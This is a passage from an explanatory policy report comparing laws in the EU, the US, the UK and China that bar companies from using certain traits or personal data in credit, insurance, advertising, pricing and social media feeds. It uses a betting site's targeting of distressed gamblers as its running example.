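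The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that even after the change, lenders may still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and state laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, while liability for credit cards, car loans and personal loans depends on state law. Plaintiffs in a pending lawsuit have also asked a federal court to set the rule aside.

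The new rule stops for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who may join a "special purpose credit program", which offers credit to people who would otherwise be denied it. These lenders can therefore no longer use those traits even to help people. ECOA also still bans "reverse redlining", in which a lender deliberately targets a protected group with unfair or predatory loans. The NCLC notes that where a lender advertises and opens branches can be evidence of targeting. This ban is the part of credit law closest to the betting site's conduct, but it requires intent, and it protects people because of their race or age, not because they are desperate for money.

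### When excluding gender hurts women

Forbidding a trait may or may not help the group that has suffered discrimination, depending on how the group's members behave compared with other people who look the same in the lender's data.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men have identical files, with the same income, job history and existing debt. Six of the women and ten of the men would default. A lender that approves anyone whose estimated risk is below 7% would approve the women and reject the men if it could use gender. Without gender, it sees 200 identical applicants with an average risk of 8% and rejects them all, including 94 women who would have repaid. If the cutoff were 9%, forbidding gender would help the men, because the lender would approve all 200 applicants, and the women would be approved either way.

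*Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) studied the effect of prohibiting a lender from using gender. The researchers used a large public data set from a global online lender to train traditional statistical models and machine-learning models under simulated laws, some of which allowed the use of gender and others prohibited it. Prohibiting it substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profit. The machine-learning models discriminated less than the traditional ones and were more profitable.

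The cause differed between the two kinds of model. The traditional models lacked a variable that helped predict repayment, as in the example above. With machine learning, removing gender also changed how the training procedure built and selected the other features. Kelley and her coauthors reduced the discrimination by rebalancing the training data between men and women and by taking gender into account when choosing the model's settings. Estimating each applicant's gender from other data reduced it further and slightly raised profit. A US lender probably could not use estimated gender in its loan decisions, because Regulation B forbids lenders to consider sex in any aspect of a credit transaction.

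This was a simulation using one lender's data, so it can't show how a real ban changed lending. The result would also reverse for a group whose members default more often than others with the same files, since hiding the trait would then help them. But it is good evidence that legislators can't assume a ban will help the people it is meant to protect, and that someone needs access to the forbidden trait to check whether it does.

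### The European rules for consumer credit

According to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023), EU member states had to write the newer Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit into national law by 20 November 2025 and apply it from 20 November 2026. The directive covers small loans and "buy now, pay later" products, but not loans of more than 100,000 euros or loans to buy a home.

The directive bars lenders from using special categories of data when they assess whether a consumer can repay. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation lists these categories: health, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, sex life and sexual orientation, race or ethnic origin, religion or philosophical belief, political opinions, and membership of a trade union. The list does not include sex or age, but a separate article of the directive forbids discrimination on grounds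 that include both. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them.

Lenders also may not use information from social networks. Banning this source is more practical than banning traits one by one, because a person's posts and contacts can reveal their health, religion, friendships and state of mind, and legislators would struggle to list every fact that a model might extract. The ban also excludes harmless facts that might have helped an applicant with no credit history.

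But permitted sources can reveal sensitive facts too. The text published by the Council of the EU requires the assessment to cover at least the consumer's income and expenses. A bank statement showing those expenses may include pharmacy bills, union dues and donations to a church. The lender then has to use the amounts but ignore what the payments reveal about the consumer, and it is much harder to check whether a lender has done that than whether it looked at someone's social media account.

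The directive forbids lenders from using health data to assess creditworthiness, but it lets an insurer that sells a policy alongside the loan consider a past cancer diagnosis for a limited time. Each member state sets the limit, which may not exceed 15 years from the end of treatment. The Council of the EU explains that many survivors face prohibitively high premiums although they have been cured for years or even decades.

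This rule forbids the input only from a certain date, which suits a trait that becomes less relevant over time. But the directive excludes home loans, for which borrowers often need life insurance.

The directive is also much stricter about assessing borrowers than about attracting them. A lender that makes a personalized offer through automated processing only has to tell the consumer so. (Rules on pricing by willingness to pay belong to the next section.)

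### Sex in European insurance

Insurers have traditionally charged people according to their expected claims. For example, they charged young men more than young women for car insurance because young men have more accidents, and they paid women less each year from a pension annuity because women live longer.

An EU directive of 2004 prohibited insurers from using sex to set premiums and benefits, but allowed member states to make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organization, challenged Belgium's use of the exception. In March 2011 the Court of Justice struck down the exception (C-236/09), effective 21 December 2012. The Court reasoned that an exception with no end date defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment.

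Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court, had gone further, arguing that sex, like race, is something people cannot influence, and that insurers use it because it is easy to record. Life expectancy depends heavily on work, diet, smoking and other habits, which are harder to measure. In her view, sex was itself a proxy, and insurers should find out about the real causes.

The ban covers the direct use of sex in new contracts, but insurers may still use other risk factors that correlate with it. The European Commission's guidelines gave the example of engine size, which an insurer may consider even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, classify such a rule as "fairness through unawareness", meaning the insurer calculates the premium without the sensitive trait. A stricter rule, demographic parity, would require men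 and women to have the same average premium.

Suppose that young men cost a car insurer 1,000 pounds a year on average and young women 600, and that it insures equal numbers of each. If it could not use sex and had no other information about them, it would have to charge everyone 800 pounds to break even, so women would pay more and men less. If a quarter of the women then gave up driving because of the price, the remaining group would be riskier on average, and the break-even premium would rise to about 829 pounds. Economists call this adverse selection.

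The insurer also knows each driver's occupation. If 80% of young drivers in one occupation are men, their average cost is 920 pounds. In an occupation where 20% are men, it is 680 pounds. By pricing on occupation, the insurer recovers 240 of the original 400-pound difference without recording anyone's sex. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, show that this is a general property of such prices: whenever permitted features correlate with the protected trait, a model that ignores the trait may still infer it. (Their proposed remedy, a "discrimination-free" premium, comes up in a later section.)

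There is some evidence that this happened in Britain. In a 2015 study, the economist Stephen McDonald compared car insurance quotes from before and after the ban. Insurers had stopped charging men and women different prices directly, but prices for young drivers rose in male-dominated occupations relative to female-dominated ones. This could have happened without insurers intending to get around the ban, because occupation becomes a stronger predictor when an insurer refits its model without sex as an input.

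The main estimate for annuities predates the ruling. Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009) modeled a ban on sex-based pricing in Britain, where people then had to convert certain retirement savings into an annuity. Such a ban should transfer money from men to women, because women collect payments for longer. They found that the transfer could be halved if insurers offered a menu of contracts instead of everyone having to buy the same one. People who expect to live longer choose different contracts from people who don't, so insurers can still partly sort customers by life expectancy without using sex.

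Boonen and colleagues report that many EU insurers responded to the ban by not collecting gender at all. This makes compliance simple, but an insurer without gender data cannot check whether its other variables have reproduced the old gender difference.

### Genetic information in American insurance

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers from using genetic information to decide eligibility or set premiums. It also generally forbids them from requesting or requiring a genetic test. The Act's definition of genetic information includes relatives' test results and family medical history, so insurers cannot get around the ban by estimating a person's genetic risk from what their parents died of.

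The Act protects people who may become ill, but it does not cover a disease that has already appeared in the applicant, because that does not count as genetic information. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 later filled most of that gap by barring health insurers from rejecting people or charging them more because of existing conditions.

Congress gave two main reasons for the genetic ban. One was past abuses, including state laws that required the sterilization of people with supposed genetic defects and discriminatory screening of African Americans for sickle cell anemia. The other was that people who fear discrimination may refuse tests that could help them or advance research. The second reason applies even if genetic data predict illness accurately, and the fear is likely to grow as the predictions improve.

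The Act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Insurers argue that adverse selection is a greater danger there, because someone who learns they carry a gene for a fatal disease can buy a very large life policy. But Florida extended protection to all three in 2020, so the federal exemption reflects political compromise at least as much as economic necessity.

### California's permitted list and Colorado's tests

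California's car insurance law lists permitted factors instead of the usual forbidden ones. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, an insurer must base premiums mainly on the driver's safety record, miles driven each year and years of driving experience, in that order of importance. It may add other factors only if the state's insurance commissioner has approved them as substantially related to the risk of loss. Using any other criterion counts as unfair discrimination.

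With a list of permitted traits, regulators don't need to foresee every trait that an insurer might exploit. Credit scores are not on California's list, so insurers there cannot use them to price car insurance, although insurers in most other states do. They also couldn't use a new variable, such as the hour at which someone shops online. A permitted list would also exclude the football fan's habit of betting after defeats.

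The weakness of California's rule lies in which factors it permits. Gender was an optional factor until the commissioner removed it in 2019, arguing that drivers cannot control it and that its relationship to risk had become doubtful. California still lets insurers consider claims in the area where a driver lives, which can correlate with race and income. The law limits this by requiring such factors to carry less weight than the three main ones.

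A 2021 Colorado law regulates the effects of insurers' use of external consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits, social media activity and education, and of the algorithms that process it. Insurers may not use either in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, color, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression, and they must test for such discrimination. Discrimination is unfair if the data correlate with a protected trait and their use produces a disproportionately negative outcome beyond what their reasonable correlation with the insurer's losses and costs justifies.

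Colorado's law doesn't require proof of intent, so it can cover a proxy that a model learned on its own. But an insurer has a defense if the data predict claims to a corresponding degree. The state's regulator started with life insurance and later extended its governance rules to car and health insurance. A draft rule from 2023 would have required life insurers to test for racial discrimination by estimating applicants' race from their names and addresses, and to investigate further if approval rates differed by five percentage points or more.

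### Why lawmakers barred these traits

A history of exclusion best explains the bans on using race, sex and marital status in American credit decisions. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) describes the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) as a response to widespread discrimination against women. When a trait is banned for this reason, a lender can't justify using it by showing that it predicts default, because earlier exclusion may be part of why it does. History explains the European insurance ruling less well, since young women had been paying less than men for car insurance and the ruling ended that advantage.

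The common argument that people can't control certain traits doesn't fully explain which ones the law forbids. Nobody chooses their age, yet the law lets American lenders use it in credit scoring and European insurers use it to set premiums. One possible justification is that everyone passes through each age, so a driver who pays more at 20 can expect to pay less at 45. Marital status and religion are protected even though people can choose to marry or change religion.

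The strongest reason for the rules on genes and past cancer is solidarity, meaning that healthier or luckier people share the costs of others. Lawmakers forbid these traits even though they can directly cause claims and predict them accurately. Boonen and colleagues point to Irish private health insurance, where premiums within a plan don't depend on a person's health. Because healthier customers help cover other people's costs, such systems need a way to stop low-risk customers from leaving and to compensate insurers that attract sicker ones.

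The main objection to using a telephone listing in credit decisions is that its causal link to repayment is doubtful. A similar doubt was part of the case against using sex to price car insurance. Bans that rest on this objection should depend on evidence. If an insurer can measure mileage and driving directly, it has less need for a crude substitute such as sex, and banning that substitute does less harm.

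The objection to the betting site's use of distress is that the site profits from a reaction that harms the customer. Lawmakers rarely had to consider this when regulating access to loans and insurance, and none of their reasons for forbidding a trait fully applies here. Gambling distress is not on the credit list, and its link to the outcome is not in doubt, because distress is why the 100 users spend 40 pounds more. Solidarity doesn't apply either, because the site is not spreading a cost that someone must bear.

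## Which traits are barred from advertising, pricing and feeds?

Advertisers, shops and social media companies make money from how people respond, as the betting site does. So, compared with the rules on loans, the rules on advertising, personalized prices and feeds are closer precedents for that site. Some of these rules bar particular traits, such as a person's health or whether they are a child. Others bar all personal data from a decision. A few stop a seller from acting on its prediction of how a customer will respond. The betting site acts on such a prediction when it picks who gets a bonus.

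### Sensitive data and children in EU advertising

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied since February 2024 to online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 26(3) forbids platforms to show advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation, even if the user consents. Article 28(2) forbids advertisements based on any profiling with a user's personal data when the platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Small companies are exempt from both rules.

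A platform can profile adults as long as it leaves out sensitive data, but it can't use a 15-year-old's profile at all. It can still show a 15-year-old an advertisement for football boots beside a football video. The platform therefore has to use age as an input to obey the rule, but only to turn targeting off.

The ban on sensitive data can also cover traits people haven't stated, and it would be weak otherwise. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU held, in a case about officials' declarations of interests in Lithuania (C-184/20), that a spouse's name can count as data about sexual orientation because it reveals the orientation indirectly. On that reasoning, a platform that infers an illness from someone's browsing is using health data. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people in the EU by their membership of LinkedIn groups, after campaign groups complained that advertisers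 could use it to reach members of groups on sensitive subjects.

The special categories of data still omit much of what makes people easy to influence, including debt, bereavement and loneliness. Gambling disorder is a health condition, so a betting site that uses a model to find people with it is arguably using health data, but the site could answer that the model only estimates spending. In any case, the DSA wouldn't cover the site's bonus emails, because a betting site is not an online platform.

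### Political advertising

EU Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025, is stricter. Anyone who uses personal data to target political ads online must have collected the data from the person concerned and have that person's explicit consent to use it for political advertising. Even then, the targeting may not involve profiling with special categories of data. The regulation also bars using personal data to target these ads at people known to be at least a year below voting age.

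Political opinions are a special category, so a party cannot use profiling to find the people most likely to agree with it. That removes what is probably the most useful variable in political targeting. Before the rules took effect, Google and Meta both decided to stop carrying political advertising in the EU, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. There is therefore little evidence on how well large platforms can deliver political advertisements without the forbidden inputs. Their withdrawal also shows that a company may respond to such a ban by dropping the whole activity, including the parts the ban was not meant to stop.

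### Article 12 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Article 12 would extend the DSA's two advertising bans to traders in general. A trader could not target advertisements by profiling if it knew with reasonable certainty that the consumer was a minor, or if the profiling used special categories of data. Platforms already subject to the DSA's bans would remain under the DSA.

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities more generally, but Article 12 contains no such ban. The *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, had recommended prohibiting any personalization that exploits vulnerabilities. It noted that companies sort people into profiles with labels such as "eating disorder" and "fragile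 senior". Before the proposal came out, Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, had suggested that the Commission might blacklist practices that exploit people in emotional distress, exhaustion, grief or physical pain, or under the influence of medication.

The omission matters because a list of sensitive data covers these states least well. Article 12 would protect someone whom an advertiser targeted because of an eating disorder, since that is a health condition, but grief and exhaustion usually aren't health conditions.

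If the proposal became law, the betting site would probably have to stop sending targeted bonuses to anyone it knew was under 18. It would have to be careful with customers whose data revealed an addiction. It could still single out customers for being in debt, unless another rule applied, such as the AI Act's ban on exploiting a person's economic situation.

The DSA and Article 12 protect a minor only if the company is reasonably certain of the user's age. Maryland's general privacy law is stricter, because it bans targeted advertising to people under 18 when the company knew *or should have known* their age.

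### Meta's removal of sensitive targeting options

Platforms have also set their own limits. In January 2022 Meta removed some "detailed targeting" options that had let advertisers choose audiences by their interest in sensitive topics. These included "World Diabetes Day", "same-sex marriage" and "Jewish holidays". The options were based on content people had engaged with rather than facts about them, but Meta accepted the concern that advertisers could misuse them to single out groups.

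A few months later, in May 2022, the investigative technology news site The Markup reported that the menu still contained options that could stand in for health conditions, religion, ethnicity and political views. Removing one label does little if an advertiser can choose a closely related one.

A larger problem is that after an advertiser chooses an audience from the menu, Meta's software selects which members of it see the advertisement, based largely on predictions of who will respond. In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) followed 132 Facebook users for three months and classified more than 32,000 advertisements from their feeds. Older participants and members of minority groups were especially likely to see problematic advertisements, such as scams and clickbait.

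In 22% of the problematic cases, the advertiser had not specified an audience. Ali and colleagues inferred that Meta's delivery system played a significant part in who saw these advertisements, though they could not inspect the system and their panel of 132 people was small. Still, removing targeting options doesn't stop scammers from reaching older people if older people are more likely to click on their advertisements.

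Google's advertising policies have covered more kinds of hardship than EU law does. Google has long told advertisers not to target people based on personal difficulties such as financial distress or bereavement. This shows that a company can write a workable rule about temporary misfortunes, at least for the audiences that advertisers choose. But a company can withdraw its policy at any time, and a policy for advertisers doesn't necessarily apply to the software that delivers their ads.

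### State laws on personalized prices

American states bar sellers from using any personal data to set prices, with exceptions, rather than listing forbidden traits. Campaigners and legislators usually call pricing based on personal data "surveillance pricing".

The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Food Retailers and Third-Party Delivery Service Providers* (2026) summarizes the federal study that prompted much of this activity. Federal Trade Commission staff found that retailers could set individual prices using details as small as mouse movements or the products a shopper leaves in an online cart without buying. Grocery stores were among the businesses using data from intermediaries that offer this service.

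Three states passed broad laws in 2026. The table is based mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of these laws, *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026).

| | Maryland | Connecticut | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Food stores of at least 15,000 square feet; food delivery services | Retailers; food delivery services | Any seller |
| Products | Food exempt from sales tax | Consumer goods and services | Groceries, including cleaning, beauty and pet products |
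| Data | Personal data, except public or de-identified data | Personal data collected through technology | Personal data, including inferred data |
| What the seller may not do | Raise a price | Set a customized price | Vary a price |
| Personal discounts | Mostly allowed | Allowed if the seller posts the terms | Allowed only on public or uniform terms |
| Start | 1 October 2026 | 2027 | 1 August 2027 |

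(The Future of Privacy Forum gives 1 February 2027 as Connecticut's start date, while ICSC's *Surveillance Pricing Legislation Gains Momentum as States Wrap Up 2026 Sessions* (2026), from a trade association for shopping centers, gives 1 July 2027.)

A ban on all personal data also covers weaknesses that no legislator thought to list, such as a habit of never comparing prices. California's list of permitted factors for car insurance has the same effect.

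Such a broad ban could also stop discounts that shoppers like, so all three states allow some. These exceptions largely determine how much protection the laws give.

### Why discounts matter

Suppose a grocery store wants to charge $5 for coffee to a customer who never checks prices, and $4 to one who does. If the normal price is $4 and the store uses personal data to raise it for the inattentive customer, the store breaks Maryland's law. But the store could set the shelf price at $5 and send the attentive customer a $1 coupon. Both customers would then pay what the store wanted, and Maryland's exception for promotional offers probably covers the coupon.

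Maryland also exempts loyalty programs that anyone can join, subscription contracts, and prices offered to customers who consent to provide personal data in exchange. A store could therefore ask shoppers to accept profiling when they install its app. Many would probably agree to get the discounts.

Connecticut's surveillance pricing law exempts discounts meant to attract, keep or win back customers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the seller must post the discount and its terms prominently. Consumer Reports' *statement on the signing of Connecticut’s surveillance pricing bill into law* still called for tighter exemptions that require public disclosure, to stop businesses from secretly profiling consumers and making them different offers. Connecticut also requires other businesses that use personal data to raise a price to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL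 DATA" in many online settings, but doesn't require the notice for discounts.

New Jersey has the strictest exceptions. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026), a discounted price must be lower than the price the seller recently charged the public in the regular course of business. The store in the example couldn't raise the price of the coffee to 5 dollars just so it could offer the coupon. The seller must also publish the conditions and offer the discount to everyone in a broad group, such as teachers or veterans, who meets them. Data used for a permitted discount may not serve any other purpose without the customer's consent.

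Loyalty programs are the main gap in New Jersey. An earlier version of the bill required all members to receive "uniform" benefits. In June 2026 a committee deleted that word and required uniform terms and conditions instead. A program may also offer individual members coupons based on their purchases. A rule such as "anyone who has not bought coffee for a month gets 1 dollar off" has uniform terms but can still separate customers who shop around from those who don't.

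Maryland's law has a second ban that works more like a traditional list of traits. The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) bars food stores and delivery services from using a person's "protected class data" in offering, advertising or selling them goods or services if this denies them an advantage that others receive. Such data is information that "alone or in combination, directly or by implication" identifies a legally protected characteristic. The words "in combination" address a weakness in the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, which assess features such as phone model and city size one at a time. But the ban covers only characteristics that discrimination law protects, so it doesn't extend to debt or grief.

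The three laws probably wouldn't stop the betting site's bonuses. Maryland's and New Jersey's laws cover groceries, and Connecticut's ban applies to retailers and food delivery. A bonus also looks more like a discount than a price increase, even though the discount is what harms a gambler in distress.

### New York and California

New York's legislature passed a broader ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), it would stop businesses from using data such as purchase history, real-time location, income or inferred household size to set individual prices. They could still change prices with demand if their algorithms didn't use consumers' personal data. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on the bill. New York already requires businesses to disclose when an algorithm uses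 personal data to set a price.

California's surveillance pricing bill, AB 2564, failed on 31 August 2026, the last day of the session. The California State Assembly's *AB 2564* (2026), which analyzes an April version, describes the bill as a blanket ban on personalized price discrimination by retailers, with exceptions for differences in cost and for publicly disclosed discounts open to everyone who qualifies. The Senate passed an amended version by 22 votes to 14, but Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk* reported that the Assembly did not approve the amendments by the midnight deadline. Consumer Watchdog's *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies After CA Assembly Buys Into Small Business Fear* blames industry opposition and says the Assembly declined to hold the vote. The California Retailers Association said it hoped to begin next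 year with areas of "genuine agreement".

### Article 13 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Existing EU law requires a trader to tell consumers when it has personalized a price through automated decision-making. Inside Privacy notes that the trader need not explain which data it used or how. A customer in financial trouble could therefore learn that a price was personalized without learning that it was higher because of their finances.

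Article 13 of the proposal would add a ban on personalizing prices by profiling, but only when the trader does so "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm" and knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Pricing that meets these conditions would automatically be unfair, so nobody would have to show separately that the trader breached professional diligence or distorted the average consumer's choices.

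New Jersey bars sellers from using personal data to set grocery prices, whether or not they know anything about the shopper's situation. Article 13 would cover far more products but protect only people whom the trader knows to be vulnerable. A trader whose pricing model never labels anyone as vulnerable could say it didn't know that a customer was.

The knowledge condition could also put careful companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two betting sites use the same model to choose bonuses, but only one has a safety team that flags customers who show signs of addiction. That site knows which customers are vulnerable, so it risks breaking Article 13 if it sends them a bonus. The other site can say it didn't know, unless a separate rule, such as Britain's guidance for gambling operators, requires it to look for those signs.

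A betting bonus might not count as a price. If it did, Article 13 would have one advantage over the American laws. It refers to harm rather than higher prices, so it could cover a discount that leads someone to gamble more.

### Price optimization in insurance

American insurance regulators have come closer than anyone to banning predicted responsiveness as an input. An insurer normally begins with the claims it expects from a customer. With "price optimization", it then adjusts the premium according to how likely the customer is to leave. If the expected cost is c and q(p) is the chance that the customer renews at premium p, the insurer

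chooses the p that maximizes (p − c) × q(p)

Suppose two drivers each cost the insurer 500 dollars a year, and it is choosing between premiums of 550 and 650 dollars.

| Driver | Chance of renewing at $550 | Expected profit | Chance of renewing at $650 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares prices every year | 90% | $45.00 | 20% | $30.00 |
| Never compares prices | 95% | $47.50 | 90% | $135.00 |

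The insurer charges the first driver $550 and the second $650, although they are equally risky. It sets these premiums with the same kind of calculation the betting site uses to choose who gets a bonus.

Maryland's insurance regulator restricted the practice in 2014, and California, Florida and other states followed. In 2015 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates state regulators, published a white paper on the subject. It recommended that insurers not adjust an individual's rate for price elasticity (how strongly the person reacts to price changes) or for the person's tendency to shop around, ask questions or complain.

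State laws already barred "unfairly discriminatory" insurance rates, which broadly means that people with the same expected costs should pay the same. Maryland's regulator rejected an Allstate pricing plan on these grounds. The Markup and Consumer Reports analyzed the plan in 2020 and found that it would have given the largest increases to customers who were already paying the most.

This precedent shows that a rule can forbid a prediction of responsiveness without listing the traits used to make it. Such a rule works in insurance because expected claims provide a baseline and many insurers must file their rates with a regulator. A betting site has no comparable baseline for how many bonuses a customer should receive, and no regulator approves its offers in advance.

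### Loyal customers in Britain

British insurers judged responsiveness more simply, by how long a customer had stayed. They offered low prices to attract people and raised them year after year for those who kept renewing. In 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reported that new customers paid about 130 pounds on average for home insurance, while those who had stayed for more than five years paid 238 pounds. It estimated that six million home and motor customers were paying high prices in 2018 and would have saved 1.2 billion pounds that year if they had paid the average price for their risk.

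Since January 2022, the FCA has required home and motor insurers to offer renewing customers a price no higher than they would offer an equivalent new customer through the same sales channel. In symbols, if x stands for everything else about the customer,

price(x, renewing) ≤ price(x, new)

An insurer can check this by running its pricing model twice, changing only whether the customer is new. Under the rule, an insurer may still reward loyalty with a lower price.

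The FCA had found that about one in three people paying high premiums showed at least one characteristic of vulnerability, such as low financial capability. The renewal rule bars insurers from using the fact that let them exploit these people, so it protects them, along with the other two-thirds, without requiring insurers to identify who is vulnerable.

When it made the rule, the FCA forecast that consumers would save 4.2 billion pounds over ten years. Customers who switched every year stood to lose, because insurers could no longer recover the cost of low first-year prices from loyal customers. Repair costs pushed up prices across the motor market soon after the rule took effect, so actual premiums are hard to compare with the forecast. The rule also leaves insurers some room to charge new customers more if other data suggest they won't shop around.

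### Feeds for minors in New York and California

Legal restrictions on personalized feeds mostly apply to children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, prohibit "addictive feeds" for users under 18 unless a parent consents. The term covers feeds that select or rank posts using information associated with the user or their device.

A feed can still show posts from accounts the user follows, for example in chronological order, and it can show search results. The laws therefore distinguish between what young people ask for and what the company infers from their behavior. A 14-year-old's feed can show posts from a fitness account she follows, but if she pauses on videos about extreme dieting, it may not use those pauses to select more of them. The laws therefore don't have to list eating disorders, depression and every other condition that viewing habits might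 reveal.

Barring behavioral data from minors' feeds also removes harmless personalization. A teenager who enjoys chess videos will have to search for new ones or follow more chess accounts. Legislators accepted that loss for minors but still let adults' feeds use behavioral data.

New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues the final version of rules she proposed in September 2025. California's law applies at first to users whom a company knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027, a company must have reasonably determined that a user is not a minor before providing such a feed without parental consent. Users of uncertain age will therefore be protected too, which is a stronger rule than the DSA's.

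The main legal objection is that choosing what to show people is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform exercises editorial judgment when it arranges posts according to its own content standards. It left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond solely to how users act online, which is a central question for systems that optimize behavior. A company that ranks posts only by predicted viewing time can hardly say that the ranking expresses its opinion of them, but most companies also apply some content standards.

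NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged California's law as a whole. In September 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit blocked a provision about displaying the number of "likes" but let most of the law stand. It left the limits on feeds in place because whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works. That November, Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own challenges, which allow courts to consider particular feeds.

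### Feeds for everyone in the EU and China

The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their feed that doesn't use profiling, but users who do nothing keep the profiled version. Similarly, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would largely require companies to provide an off switch for design features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling.

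Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered switching these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% favored letting people opt in. The people who most need an off switch, such as gamblers at risk from personalized bonuses, are also likely to find it hardest to use.

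China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, are the broadest of these. Companies must let users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and choose or delete the tags the system uses to describe them. In effect, users can choose which inputs to forbid, although deleting a tag helps only if the system doesn't infer the same trait from their behavior.

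The Chinese rules also restrict purposes. Companies may not design models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and may not use recommendations to lead minors into internet addiction. When selling to consumers, they may not use people's preferences or buying habits to impose unreasonable differences in prices or other terms. The ban on models that encourage excessive spending fits the betting site's software better than any European or American rule above. But the regulator has wide discretion over what counts as "excessive" or "unreasonable", and a company can't tell from the wording alone which data it must remove.

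The table lists the position in December 2026. "Sensitive data" means the EU's special categories of data.

| Trait or data | Practice | Jurisdiction | Status in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Profiled advertising on online platforms | EU | In force |
| Being a minor | Profiled advertising on online platforms | EU | In force |
| Sensitive data; being at least a year below voting age | Targeted political advertising online | EU | In force |
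| Sensitive data; being a minor | Profiled advertising by traders generally | EU | Proposed |
| Being a minor or vulnerable | Harmful pricing based on profiling | EU | Proposed |
| Personal data | Raising food prices | Maryland | In force |
| Protected characteristics | Denying advantages to customers of food stores and delivery services | Maryland | In force |
| Personal data | Customized retail prices | Connecticut | Enacted; starts in 2027 |
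| Personal data, including inferred data | Varying grocery prices | New Jersey | Enacted; starts in August 2027 |
| Personal data | Individual prices | New York | Passed by the legislature; governor has until 31 December |
| Personal data | Personalized retail prices | California | Failed in August 2026 |
| Price elasticity; propensity to shop around | Insurance rates | Several US states | In force |
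| Being an existing customer | Higher home and motor insurance prices at renewal | UK | In force |
| Data about a minor's behavior | Personalized feeds without parental consent | New York | Enacted; starts 180 days after final rules |
| Data about a minor's behavior | Personalized feeds without parental consent | California | Enacted; companies have challenged it |
| Preferences and buying habits | Unreasonable differences in prices | China | In force |

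## What reasons could justify forbidding a trait?

The laws described so far bar companies from using facts as different as a person's religion, an old cancer diagnosis and how long a customer has been with an insurer. No single reason explains all these bans, and philosophers and legal scholars offer at least four. A company that uses a trait may treat some people as inferior, manipulate them, expose something private, or leave unlucky people to bear a burden alone. These reasons justify forbidding different traits, so the traits a legislature forbids depend on which reasons it accepts.

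### Unequal treatment

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them. Demeaning people means treating them as having less moral worth, from a position of enough power or status to put them down. On this view, a school may seat its pupils by surname but not by race, because seating by race, after a history of segregation, marks some pupils as inferior. Neither the school's motives nor statistical accuracy determines whether the treatment is wrong.

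In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong when it fails to respect people, which includes treating them as individuals who make their own choices. On his view, a company may use statistics about groups, but it must also give reasonable weight to what each person has chosen to do. A lender fails this standard if it rejects a 22-year-old because young people often default, while ignoring her four years of punctual payments.

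Both accounts explain why race and sex appear on so many lists. They help less with the betting site's 100 gamblers in distress. The site doesn't exclude these gamblers or publicly rank them below other customers. Its model relies on each user's own deposits, so the site treats them more as individuals than most lenders treat borrowers.

### Manipulation

The gamblers' complaint is easier to state as one about manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. It treats the damage to autonomy as more serious than the money people can lose. On this view, a gambler who takes the bonus and wins can still complain of being manipulated.

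In *Online Manipulation* (2019), the same three scholars cite press reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". (Facebook denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state.) The law professor Ryan Calo had warned of this kind of targeting in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). Sellers have long relied on biases that nearly everyone shares, for example by charging 9.99 instead of 10. Calo argues that a company with detailed records can find out when a particular person is vulnerable, or make them so. He imagines someone trying not to snack who gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop when least able to resist.

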